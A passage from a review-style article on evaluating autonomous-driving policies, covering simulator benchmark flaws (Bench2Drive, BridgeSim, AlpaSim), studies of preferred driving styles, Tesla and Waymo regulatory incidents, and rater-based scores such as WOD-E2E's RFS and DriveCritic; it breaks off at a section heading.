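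High scores on Bench2Drive may also depend on familiarity. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that models train in the same towns where Bench2Drive tests them. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, warn that benchmarks which reuse training scenarios can reward memorisation. Their benchmark pairs 100 ordinary routes with 100 altered ones, which include 17 new kinds of scenario. Comparing the two routes in each pair shows how much performance a policy loses in unfamiliar situations.

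### When the controller does the driving

In open-loop tests, a network without camera input had matched leading planners on distance error. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in closed loop. Its baseline used no sensor data, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, it scored 48.6, close to the camera-based UniAD (53.4) and VAD (52.4).

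Bench2Drive's default controller helps explain this. Under certain conditions it discards the steering implied by the policy's path and steers towards the route point instead. In some scenarios it does this on more than half of all frames. When this override was switched off, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at 52.5. The default controller had therefore hidden UniAD's steering errors, which a closed-loop test is meant to expose. Only these two of the study's eight models use that controller, so the fault doesn't explain the newer models' high scores.

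Bench2Drive's comfort score counts the one-second intervals in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within set limits, so a stationary car passes every time. Coding errors also exaggerated the jerk of moving cars. Across the eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and counted stretches of road instead of seconds, the correlation fell to 0.06.

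### BridgeSim: why good plans become bad drives

Bench2Drive results can't explain why a policy with high scores on real recordings drives badly, because Bench2Drive's towns, images and traffic all differ from those recordings. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) converts recorded scenes from NAVSIM, Waymo and nuScenes into a common format and runs them in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator. Adapters convert the images to each policy's input format, and every policy uses the same controllers. In the main test, the policies drove through 421 converted NAVSIM scenarios for eight seconds each, replanning every half-second while the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

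The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by the average EPDMS during the drive, calculated without its progress term. The last column below gives the score after the researchers added their own corrections.

| Policy | Route completed | Average EPDMS | Driving score | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 98.9 | 92.0 | 91.1 | – |
| openpilot | 82.2 | 79.5 | 64.8 | – |
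| RAP | 70.7 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 80.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 61.3 | 69.7 | 43.3 | 67.8 |
| DrivoR | 64.7 | 66.5 | 42.8 | – |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59.7 | 64.7 | 37.8 | – |
| UniAD | 55.3 | 57.6 | 31.0 | – |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 45.9 | 62.0 | 29.8 | 61.5 |

*Driving on Registers* reported that DrivoR almost equalled human drivers on PDMS, but DrivoR's driving score here is less than half theirs. DiffusionDriveV2 beats the original DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM but does much worse here.

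Zhao and colleagues divided the loss between two causes. The first is appearance, since a policy trained on photographs may not recognise a road in MetaDrive's simpler images. When they replaced only the images and kept every car's position the same, the planned paths became much less accurate. They then trained a network on matching pairs of photographs and renderings to translate the features a policy extracts from one kind of image into those it would extract from the other. This recovered most of the lost accuracy.

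The researchers call the second cause objective mismatch. Open-loop training treats a plan as if the car will follow all of it. In closed loop, the car follows only the first part before planning again, and by then its position and the traffic have changed. The researchers tested policies that propose several paths and choose one. In one version, each policy chose using its own learned scores. In the other, the simulator chose the path with the best true EPDMS. The policies drove better in the second version, and the gap widened as the drives grew from 4 seconds, the length of one plan, to 16 seconds.

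This is why Zhao and colleagues call the mismatch the main cause. Translating the image features repairs much of the damage from appearance, but a policy with an accurate representation of the scene can still choose a bad path. The experiment shows that the policies' own proposals often included better paths than the ones they chose. It doesn't prove that open-loop training caused the bad choices, because the simulator chose among the proposals using exact scene data and nearly the same rules that determined the final score. Zhao and colleagues also count compounding errors as part of "objective mismatch," so the term covers more than one fault.

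*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) provides some independent evidence that factors other than perception also limit driving performance. Giving VAD exact information about the scene, instead of what it had learned to extract from cameras, raised its Driving Score in CARLA only from 44.3 to 48.8. In the opposite experiment, replacing the exact information used by a planner called PLUTO with VAD's camera features lowered its score only from 64.7 to 61.4.

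### Choosing again without retraining

BridgeSim's corrections leave the policy's weights unchanged. Besides translating the image features, they rescore every proposed path $\mathbf a$ in the current situation $s_t$:

$$
\hat Q(s_t,\mathbf a)=R_k+\gamma^{k}\,\mathbb E[V(s_{t+k})]-\gamma^{H}\,\mathbb E[V(s_{t+H})].
$$

$R_k$ is the reward for the $k$ steps the car carries out before it plans again, and $H$ is the length of the whole plan. $V$ is the expected reward from a given moment onwards, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Subtracting the last term removes the rewards expected after the plan ends, which nobody can predict well. The car also keeps the rest of its previous plan unless a new one scores higher, which prevents it from switching back and forth between plans.

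The corrections raised the three tested policies' scores by 25 to 32 points with replayed traffic and by 14 to 22 points with reacting or aggressive traffic. But the rescoring assumes access to an accurate map and the speed and acceleration of everyone nearby. The original policies did not receive this information, so part of the gain may come from it. The ride also became rougher. DiffusionDrive's score for smoothly continuing its earlier motion fell from 92 to 36.

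### Traffic that never gives way

Most of these results depend on road users who repeat what they did when they were recorded. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreates 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA and fills them with 800 scenes from 100 hours of roadside video. The cameras are high enough to record people and vehicles that a car's own cameras would miss behind a lorry. The recorded traffic is more realistic than hand-written scenarios, but it doesn't respond to the policy. If the policy's car enters the intersection two seconds later than the recorded car did, a driver who would have waited for it may drive straight into it.

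Yu and colleagues knew the limits of replay but chose it because simulating reactions for everyone at a busy junction is slow, and because they consider existing models of reacting drivers immature. Such models can behave erratically in dense traffic, and researchers lack reliable criteria for judging whether the interactions are realistic.

*Lao Siji*, the November 2026 study that adapted openpilot to AlpaSim, shows how replay can distort a result. The study tried making the car stop where the human driver had stopped and wait as long, but this produced no measurable improvement. When the car stopped on time but pulled away late, the replayed vehicle behind ran into it. AlpaSim's scoring also ignores traffic lights, so the car got no credit for waiting at red lights.

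Replay may also turn near misses into collisions, because replayed cars can't brake, as real drivers might, for a car that pulls out early. The study's final policy had 35 at-fault front collisions for which the human's timing was known. In 31 of them, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. The test therefore shows that the policy went too soon, but not whether anybody would have been hurt.

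Simulated traffic that reacts to the car also biases the results. In BridgeSim, RAP scored 52 with replayed traffic, 60 when the other vehicles followed car-following rules, and 52 when some of them behaved aggressively, although the drives may not all have been equally long. Rule-following vehicles keep to their lanes and brake to preserve a gap, but they don't wave anybody through or close a gap out of impatience. A policy that forces its way into a queue can succeed in simulation because the car behind always brakes. Researchers can measure how closely simulated drivers resemble real ones, but a high Driving Score isn't evidence of that resemblance.

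### Streets that blur and flicker

Reconstructed streets look more like real ones than CARLA's towns do, but only while the car stays on the recorded route and nothing else moves. Zhao and colleagues found blurring and ghost images around moving vehicles in HUGSIM, which driving policies often treated as obstacles. In DriveArena, which generates its images with a neural network, lane markings differed between the front and rear cameras, and junctions changed shape from one moment to the next. MetaDrive avoids these faults because it draws every view from the same geometry, but its images are much plainer.

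*Lao Siji* tested several models in 433 AlpaSim scenes. A drive scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route corridor. Otherwise, it got full marks if the car covered 80% of the distance the human drove. Four planners that had never trained on these renderings, including UniAD, AutoVLA and DrivoR, scored zero in at least half of the scenes. *Lao Siji* cautions that these results reflect the change in appearance from the planners' training images as much as their driving.

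Openpilot's results suggest that the appearance of simulated images isn't always the main obstacle. The shipped model scored zero in 247 scenes. After the researchers gave it route information and trained it further on recorded human driving, without any AlpaSim images, the number of zero-scoring scenes fell to 91. Training inside the simulator reduced it to about 35. The original model failed largely because it could not follow a route through a junction.

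The choice of simulator can also reverse a ranking. Of the five models that had not trained in AlpaSim, the shipped openpilot model scored highest there and lowest on HUGSIM, where it often stalled before reaching its goal.

### Finishing first, courtesy second

A driver who lets a waiting pedestrian cross, or leaves a gap for a merging car, arrives a little later. The Driving Score doesn't reward this, and some benchmarks penalise the delay through minimum speeds, time limits or measures of progress. The Driving Score penalises hitting a pedestrian but not frightening one, and a car that cuts in sharply loses no points as long as it doesn't touch anyone or break a listed rule.

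A benchmark's scoring can influence how researchers train a policy. In *Lao Siji*, the program that corrected the policy's path could correct its speed upwards but never downwards, partly because the benchmark penalises slow driving. Braking for a vehicle ahead depended on openpilot's existing estimate of that vehicle's position and speed, and on a hand-written rule. When the researchers removed this rule and two minor ones, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76. The finished policy came third in NVIDIA's 2026 challenge, although its training had not taught it to yield to crossing traffic or to brake hard in an emergency.

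## Do people want a self-driving car to drive as they do?

In several simulator studies, people preferred to be driven more cautiously than they drove themselves. Other studies found that a ride felt better when it resembled the person's own driving. A car that copied its owner's driving perfectly might therefore disappoint the owner as a passenger. It might also break the law, because human drivers often do. Pedestrians, other drivers, police officers and regulators also have expectations of the car.

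### Passengers in a replay of their own driving

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen, and to return later as passengers. In the second session, the car drove each student through some of the same situations in four styles: the student's own recorded driving, a different student's, and two styles the researchers had recorded themselves, one clearly aggressive and one clearly defensive.

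The students didn't know that one of the styles was their own. To disguise it, the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the situations and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble. The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each drive a defensiveness score, an average of measurements such as the gap to the car ahead, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in a turn.

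On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own ($p=0.012$). The difference was significant in only two of the four tasks, one with a lane change in front of fast traffic and one with a stop at a light before a left turn. In another task, several students had driven more defensively than the defensive car, and the students on average preferred a more aggressive style. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

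The students' preferences matched the style they believed was their own much more closely than their actual style. In each task, 80–93% gave their top rating to the style they thought was most like theirs, and the defensiveness of their preferred and believed styles was closely correlated (0.86). But 46–67% had identified the wrong style as their own, and the correlation between believed and actual style was only 0.40.

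The study had only 15 students, six of whom preferred their own style in every task. The significance test treats about 60 preferences as independent although they came from the same 15 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The students also rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so some may have decided that a style was theirs because they liked it.

### Being steered along a country road

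Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a more realistic simulator, a complete car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants in Germany stopped because of motion sickness, leaving 32. Participants first steered along a five-kilometre rural road with more than 30 bends, supposedly to get to know it, while the researchers secretly recorded them. They then rode along the same road, in clear weather and in rain, while the car replayed their own steering or followed one of three programmed styles.

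The researchers based the programmed styles on measurements of real drivers. The passive style cornered gently and moved about 20 centimetres away from oncoming lorries. The lane-centre style aimed for the middle of the lane and did not adjust for lorries. The sporty style cut bends and allowed the hardest cornering. All three had the same target speed, so they differed mainly in steering, although the sporty car took bends faster.

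| Steering style | Trust (out of 5) | Ride comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 3.95 | 8.40 | 8.34 |
| Lane centre | 3.89 | 7.92 | 7.94 |
| Participant's own, replayed | 3.55 | 7.06 | 6.96 |
| Sporty | 3.04 | 5.80 | 5.73 |

The passive style did better than a replay of the participants' own steering on all three ratings. Participants also judged that it assessed the situation better. Oncoming lorries made them less relaxed during the replay but hardly affected them in the passive car. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay as their own driving.

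Some participants may have disliked the wobble in the replay of their own driving more than its style, so caution may not fully explain their ratings. A replay includes the unsteadiness of a person steering an unfamiliar simulator, while a programmed controller steers smoothly. Participants rated the lane-centre style as more reliable than their own steering, even though it was less cautious than the passive style and ignored the lorries.

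In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen people drove on a simulated motorway and then adjusted an automated car with on-screen controls until they found its driving comfortable. With their chosen settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, left larger gaps and stayed closer to the middle of the lane.

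Some of these differences may have come from the car's software rather than participants' preferences. Participants could adjust speed, acceleration, following distance, overtaking and lane changes, but the study describes no control for the car's position within its lane. The larger following distances are better evidence of what people wanted, because participants could adjust them directly.

### When resemblance makes the ride better

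Peng, Wei and colleagues, in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, found some support for making a car drive as its passenger does. In a moving simulator, 24 people rode along a copy of a British road and rated their comfort from −5 to +5 on each of 24 stretches. Two of the car's three driving styles were recordings of other people's driving, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a network trained to imitate ten drivers.

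The researchers also recorded how each participant drove the same road. For each stretch, they measured how far the automated drive differed from the participant's:

$$
d(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-B_i)^2}.
$$

Here $A_i$ might be the automated car's speed at the $i$-th of $n$ points along the stretch, and $B_i$ the participant's speed at the same point. Participants were more comfortable when this difference was small for speed, yaw (the direction the car points in) and longitudinal jerk (how abruptly braking or acceleration changes). But they were more comfortable when the difference in side-to-side jerk was large.

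This contradicts the preference for caution less than it seems to. The formula squares each difference, so a car 5 mph slower than the participant gets the same value as one 5 mph faster. It therefore can't show whether people would like a car that drives slightly slower than they do. Similarity also explained only 4% of the variation in comfort ratings, and the simulated road had no interactions with other traffic, where caution might matter most.

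In a doctoral thesis, Peng reports that people found the two recordings of human driving more comfortable than the network's driving, and the defensive recording the most comfortable. People can therefore prefer human driving to robotic driving and still want the car to drive more carefully than they do.

Imitation training doesn't guarantee a human-like ride. The network learned from ten drivers who cut bends, but it mostly stayed near the lane centre. It planned only one second ahead and often changed speed, and Peng and colleagues classed it as machine-like.

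Earlier research is also divided. Haselberger and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred their own style, several that found the opposite, and two in which the preference depended on age. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. One exception is *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023), a study of 42 participants on a German motorway, in which preferences depended partly on how human-like and how safe the car seemed.

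### What passengers look for

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, point out that earlier studies often recruited technology enthusiasts and focused on drivers rather than passengers. A driver who hands over control for a few minutes may want the car to drive differently than a taxi passenger would.

Riders in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) praised the car for staying attentive and for giving much the same ride every time. One was glad to have no driver who smoked or swore. But these riders were comparing the car with hired drivers, so their praise doesn't show whether they would have wanted it to drive as they do.

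Passengers also judge whether the car has noticed a hazard. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) compared a calm and a more dynamic driving style, each with and without a pedestrian. The pedestrian made no difference to the lowest comfort rating in the calm car but caused the most severe discomfort in the dynamic one. Some participants trusted the calm car more after it braked in good time for the pedestrian.

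That trust could be misplaced, because a passenger can see that the car slowed early but not why. For instance, a passenger could mistake the effect of DiffusionDrive's habitually short plans for attentiveness.

### The people outside the car

Other road users need to predict what the car will do, which may be hard even when its passengers find the ride comfortable. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people drove in traffic with an automated car that was merging. Some found it aggressive or hard to interpret. One said that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another complained of abrupt changes in speed. Several responded by keeping their distance or waiting for it to act first. If the automated car also waits, both cars are delayed and it is unclear which will go first.

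Smooth driving can serve both groups. An expert in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argued that gradual braking and smooth merging help other people understand the car. Yielding is more contentious, and another expert advised against doing it unnecessarily because it could confuse or unsettle passengers. A pedestrian at the kerb may welcome such a stop, but the driver behind has to brake for no obvious reason.

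Police officers and regulators judge the car by still other standards. A police officer expects a driver to obey a hand signal even when the traffic light is green. Regulators are responsible for every car running the same software, so they have to consider that thousands of cars can repeat something that seems harmless when one driver does it, such as bending a traffic rule slightly.

### Rolling through stop signs

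Many drivers slow down at a stop sign, see nobody and roll through. This saves the passenger a few seconds, and the driver behind may well expect it. But it is illegal, and it puts a pedestrian the driver has overlooked at more risk than a full stop would.

Tesla's 2022 recall over rolling stops concerned a feature that engineers had programmed, not behaviour that a network had learned from human drivers. The recall covered nearly 54,000 US cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Tesla's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the feature allowed a car to pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if listed conditions were met. For example, the software had to detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and every road entering it had to have a speed limit of 30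 miles per hour or less. Tesla removed the feature with a software update and said it knew of no crashes caused by it.

In 2024, Tesla widely released version 12 of the software, which replaced much of the hand-written driving code with a network trained on human driving. Such a network can learn to roll through stop signs without anyone programming it to. Suppose nine in ten recorded drivers pass the sign at 2 metres per second and the tenth stops. A policy that outputs the single speed with the lowest expected squared error would pass the sign at $0.9\times2+0.1\times0=1.8$ metres per second, almost as fast as the majority.

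While demonstrating a test version in August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that very few people stop completely at stop signs. Regulators required full stops, he said, so the company had to look for recordings of drivers who made them. Selecting those recordings makes the policy more lawful but less like a typical driver, and it means that engineers have again decided what good driving is.

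Letting passengers choose a driving style doesn't remove the conflict with the law. In October 2025, Tesla introduced a faster setting called Mad Max, and some owners reported that it exceeded speed limits. In response, NHTSA asked Tesla for information. A personalised driving model, trained to suit its owner's taste, could raise the same problem.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

Also in October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. It covered about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In the reports, cars had driven through red lights, entered lanes for oncoming traffic or turned from the wrong lane. Several complaints concerned one junction in Maryland, and Tesla told the agency it had corrected the problem there.

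The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA decides whether a suspected defect needs a fuller analysis. Many of the reports were complaints from owners. The software requires a human driver to supervise it, so in each case it matters whether the driver had time to intervene.

NHTSA did not attribute the violations to imitation learning when it opened the case. Copying bad habits is a less convincing explanation here than for stop signs, because most drivers stop at red lights. A policy might instead have misidentified the light for its lane, or it might have learned to follow the car ahead, which would be a form of causal confusion. Outsiders can't distinguish these possibilities without access to the software and the recorded drives.

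### Waymo and school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was letting children off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year.

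Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars in December 2025. The recall report described cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on while the bus's signals were still active. Waymo had already updated the software in November, but the Austin district reported more violations after the company told it about improvements. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, opened its own investigation.

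Slowing and then continuing may be the right way to pass a stopped delivery van, but drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing lights because a child may step out from behind it, even if the road looks clear. A policy trained on average driving around large stopped vehicles could miss that distinction, but the same error could come from a badly written rule or a failure to recognise the flashing lights. Neither the recall nor the school district's complaints established that imitation training was the cause.

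### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The decision followed two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). In the first, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

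In the second, a Waymo car on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break, in which officers drive ahead of traffic to slow it or hold it back. Most human drivers understand that they must stay behind the patrol car, even if a lane beside it is open.

Besides these two events, the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. The company also suspended freeway rides elsewhere, affecting five operating areas in all (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

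To resume driverless freeway driving in California, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It can keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Neither the DMV, in its published reasons, nor Waymo, in its reply, linked the incidents to imitation training. Such training may have contributed, because construction closures and traffic breaks are much rarer than ordinary freeway driving, and a policy trained on recordings would have few examples of them to copy.

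### Fewer crashes, but not fewer kinds of complaint

Waymo's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes, as Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports. That works out to about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 3.8 for human drivers. The gap was wider for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

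An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, also favoured Waymo. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical, because crash data for driverless cars are harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Such comparisons depend on which crashes the researchers count and which human drivers they choose. In both studies, however, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers.

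This is consistent with the regulators' complaints, because a car that illegally passes a school bus or enters a closed construction lane adds nothing to the crash count if it hits nobody. An average over all roads can also hide a weakness on one type of road. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides only in November 2025, so its overall record is weaker evidence about freeways than the total mileage suggests.

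The low crash rate isn't evidence that copying humans produces safe driving, either, because Waymo's published figures don't separate the effect of the learned driving from that of the validation layer. They also don't measure how closely the cars drive like people. A car with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers must drive differently from them in some important way, even if its passengers find the ride natural.

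## How can human judgement of driving be turned into a score?

Some researchers ask trained raters to grade possible paths. Others ask a person which of two paths is better, or measure how closely simulated driving resembles recorded traffic. These scores capture some judgements that distance errors and fixed rules miss. But they depend heavily on which scenes the researchers choose and what the raters can see, and none tests whether a policy brakes for the same reason as a human driver.

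### A dataset of rare moments

Ordinary driving is a weak test of judgement because there is usually one obvious thing to do. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 4,021 unusual 20-second segments from Waymo's driving logs. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a public contest based on this dataset, mentions construction zones during marathons and pedestrians falling off scooters.

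To estimate how rare such events are, the researchers searched 6.4 million miles of logs with hand-written rules and language models, which selected 0.1% of the distance. People then rejected about 70% of that, leaving 0.03% of the total. Waymo's contest page gives 0.003%, but the paper's figures support 0.03%. The logs include driving by Waymo's own software, so the recorded path isn't always a human's.

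A policy in the contest receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a route command, and has to plan the next five seconds.

### How raters grade a path

Raters work through each segment in four steps:

1. They watch the whole recording and pick the critical moment. This is the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has begun to respond.
2. A forecasting model generates up to 64 paths the car could take from there. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually passes on fewer than 12.
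3. The raters choose three of these paths. At least one must be good driving, and the others should show different and possibly worse decisions.
4. They grade each path from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points if it is unsafe, 2 if it is illegal and 2 if it reacts too late. They deduct 1 point for unnecessary braking and 1 for inefficiency, and may deduct more when several faults occur together. The best of the three paths always has at least 6 points.

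Suppose a cyclist wobbles into the lane. A path that slows promptly and leaves room gets 10. One that stops unnecessarily and then hesitates gets 8, and one that reacts late and passes too close gets 6. Applied literally, the scale would also give 8 to a path whose only fault was hitting the cyclist, though in practice a collision will often involve other faults, such as a late reaction.

The choice of moment may also help policies that rely on shortcuts. Xu and colleagues wanted to limit bias from the car's past motion, but if the car has already begun to brake, a policy could infer the right answer from the falling speed and keep braking without recognising the cyclist, as in the copycat problem.

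### The Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) measures how closely a policy's plan matches one of the three graded paths. It compares positions at three and five seconds, and allows some error at each. At three seconds the basic tolerance is 4 metres forwards or backwards and 1 metre sideways. At five seconds it is 7.2 metres and 1.8 metres. Both tolerances shrink at low speed, according to

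$$
\mathrm{scale}(v)=\begin{cases}0.5 & v<1.4\\[2pt] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{v-1.4}{11-1.4} & 1.4\le v<11\\[2pt] 1 & v\ge 11,\end{cases}
$$

where $v$ is the initial speed of the rater's path in metres per second. The plan's score against a path that raters graded $r$ is

$$
s=r\times 0.1^{\max(e-1,\,0)},\qquad e=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right).
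$$

$\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's forward and sideways errors, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the scaled tolerances. A plan within both tolerances gets the path's full grade. If either error exceeds its tolerance, the score falls by a factor of ten each time $e$ increases by 1. RFS takes the best score over the three paths at each time, averages the scores for the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

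For example, suppose raters give 10 to a path with an initial speed of 6.2 metres per second. The scale is $0.5+0.5\times4.8/9.6=0.75$, so the forward tolerance is 3 metres at three seconds and 5.4 metres at five. A plan follows the same line but is 3.9 metres ahead of the path at three seconds, so $e=3.9/3=1.3$ and the score is $10\times0.1^{0.3}\approx5.0$. At five seconds the plan is 5.0 metres ahead, within the tolerance, so it scores 10. The average of the two scores is about 7.5.

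The contest rules differ slightly from the paper's. Waymo matches a plan with the closest graded path instead of the one that gives the highest score, and applies the minimum score of 4 only to plans outside every tolerance zone. Under these rules, a plan that copies a path graded 2 scores 2, while a plan that turns the wrong way scores 4. In the paper's version, both score 4. Neither version measures how bad a plan is if it matches none of the graded paths.

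### What the tolerance allows

Grading several paths reduces the averaging problem, which caused the plan with the lowest squared error in the earlier example to drive into a crate. Suppose raters give both ways around the crate a 10, the car reaches the crate after three seconds, where the full tolerance applies, and all the paths have rejoined by five seconds. A plan that passes on either side scores 10. A plan that aims at the crate is 1.5 metres from the nearest rated path at three seconds. It scores 3.2 there and 10 at five seconds, so RFS correctly ranks it lower but still gives it an average of 6.6, even though it hits the crate.

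In other cases a collision doesn't lower the RFS at all. The forward tolerance at three seconds is never less than 2 metres. If raters give 10 to a path that stops 0.8 metres behind a lorry, a plan that goes a metre further hits the lorry and also scores 10. Waymo made the forward tolerance wide because cameras judge distance imprecisely. RFS also doesn't measure what happens between the two times it checks.

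Raters can judge scenes that fixed rules handle badly. PDMS, the rule-based score from the NAVSIM benchmark, needs a labelled position for every obstacle, which is hard to provide for a flock of birds. A car that swerves off the road to avoid a crash also scores 0 on PDMS, whereas a rater can approve the swerve.

### RFS compared with distance error

Xu and colleagues compared RFS with average displacement error (ADE) for 19 contest entries and found that the two agreed only loosely. WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs, at 2.8 metres, but a lower RFS than most entries. HMVLM, which uses a language model, had a worse ADE than many entries but an RFS near the top. The contest rules measure ADE from the path that raters graded highest, so a bad recorded drive can't explain the disagreement. But ADE, unlike RFS, still penalises a plan for following the second of two good paths.

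This shows that the two scores differ, but not that RFS is better. To test RFS itself, Xu and colleagues improved a simple model in steps that they expected to help with rare events. Its RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.22 with training on the new dataset, to 7.30 with more cameras, and to 7.39 when it sampled several plans. The score rose at each step, as expected, but the total gain was 0.25 points, and the test relies on the assumption that each step improved the driving.

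The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports a more direct check, in which a simulated car followed paths that had an RFS while other road users reacted to it. The researchers measured collisions, progress and departures from the road. The path with the best RFS also did best on these measurements 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path with the best ADE. The car kept to a fixed path, so the result doesn't show how well RFS predicts the driving of a policy that keeps replanning.

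### Asking which of two paths is better

A grade from 0 to 10 can be hard to interpret. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) objected that nobody could say what separates a 7 from an 8 on Waymo's scale without a public rubric, though the *WOD-E2E* paper does contain one. They instead asked the simpler question of which of two paths is better.

Song and colleagues first scored the human drivers in NAVSIM with EPDMS, the extended version of PDMS. The drivers averaged 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. They scored almost perfectly on collisions and road boundaries, but only 0.87–0.90 on lane keeping and 0.87–0.88 on progress. In the low-scoring scenes, the researchers often found sensible driving, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle or slowing down out of caution.

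They then searched for scenes of this kind and paired each human path with one from a fixed library. The test set has 1,166 pairs:

- In 663 pairs, one path strays from the centre of its lane and the other stays in lane but makes less progress. The human's path may be either one.
- In 503 pairs, the human made little progress and the other path goes much further. EPDMS finds no other difference between them.

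The paper's main author chose the better path in every test pair and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. Song and colleagues then trained a vision-language model, which reads images and text, to make the same choices. The model received camera images, an overhead map showing both paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for lane keeping and progress.

| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
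|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| GPT-5, without special training | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic's trained model | 76.0% |

### Why 41% is not a general failure rate

EPDMS did worse than chance because the researchers had looked for scenes where it was likely to be wrong. In the 503 progress pairs, EPDMS always gives the higher score to the path that goes further. The annotator preferred the human's slower path in 304 of them, so EPDMS could match the annotator in only the other 199. In the lane-keeping pairs, failing the lane check lowers the score as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress, so EPDMS often scores a car that waits behind an obstacle higher than one that moves around it. The 41.4% therefore shows that EPDMS misjudges some kinds of scene, but doesn't measure how often these errors matter in ordinary traffic.

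The trained model's 76.0% also needs caution, because always choosing the human's path would have scored higher. The annotator chose that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%. The model wasn't given the information about which path was the human's, which made its task harder. But its training labels also favoured human drivers, because Song and colleagues automatically marked the human's path as better in every lane-keeping pair used for training. GPT-5 labelled the rest. The model may therefore have learned partly to recognise recorded driving. When the researchers swapped the order of the two paths, it picked the same path in only 81.8% of pairs.

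The labels also come from one expert, so the 76% measures agreement with that person's taste. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether other people would agree with the labels.

### Removing the ambiguous pairs

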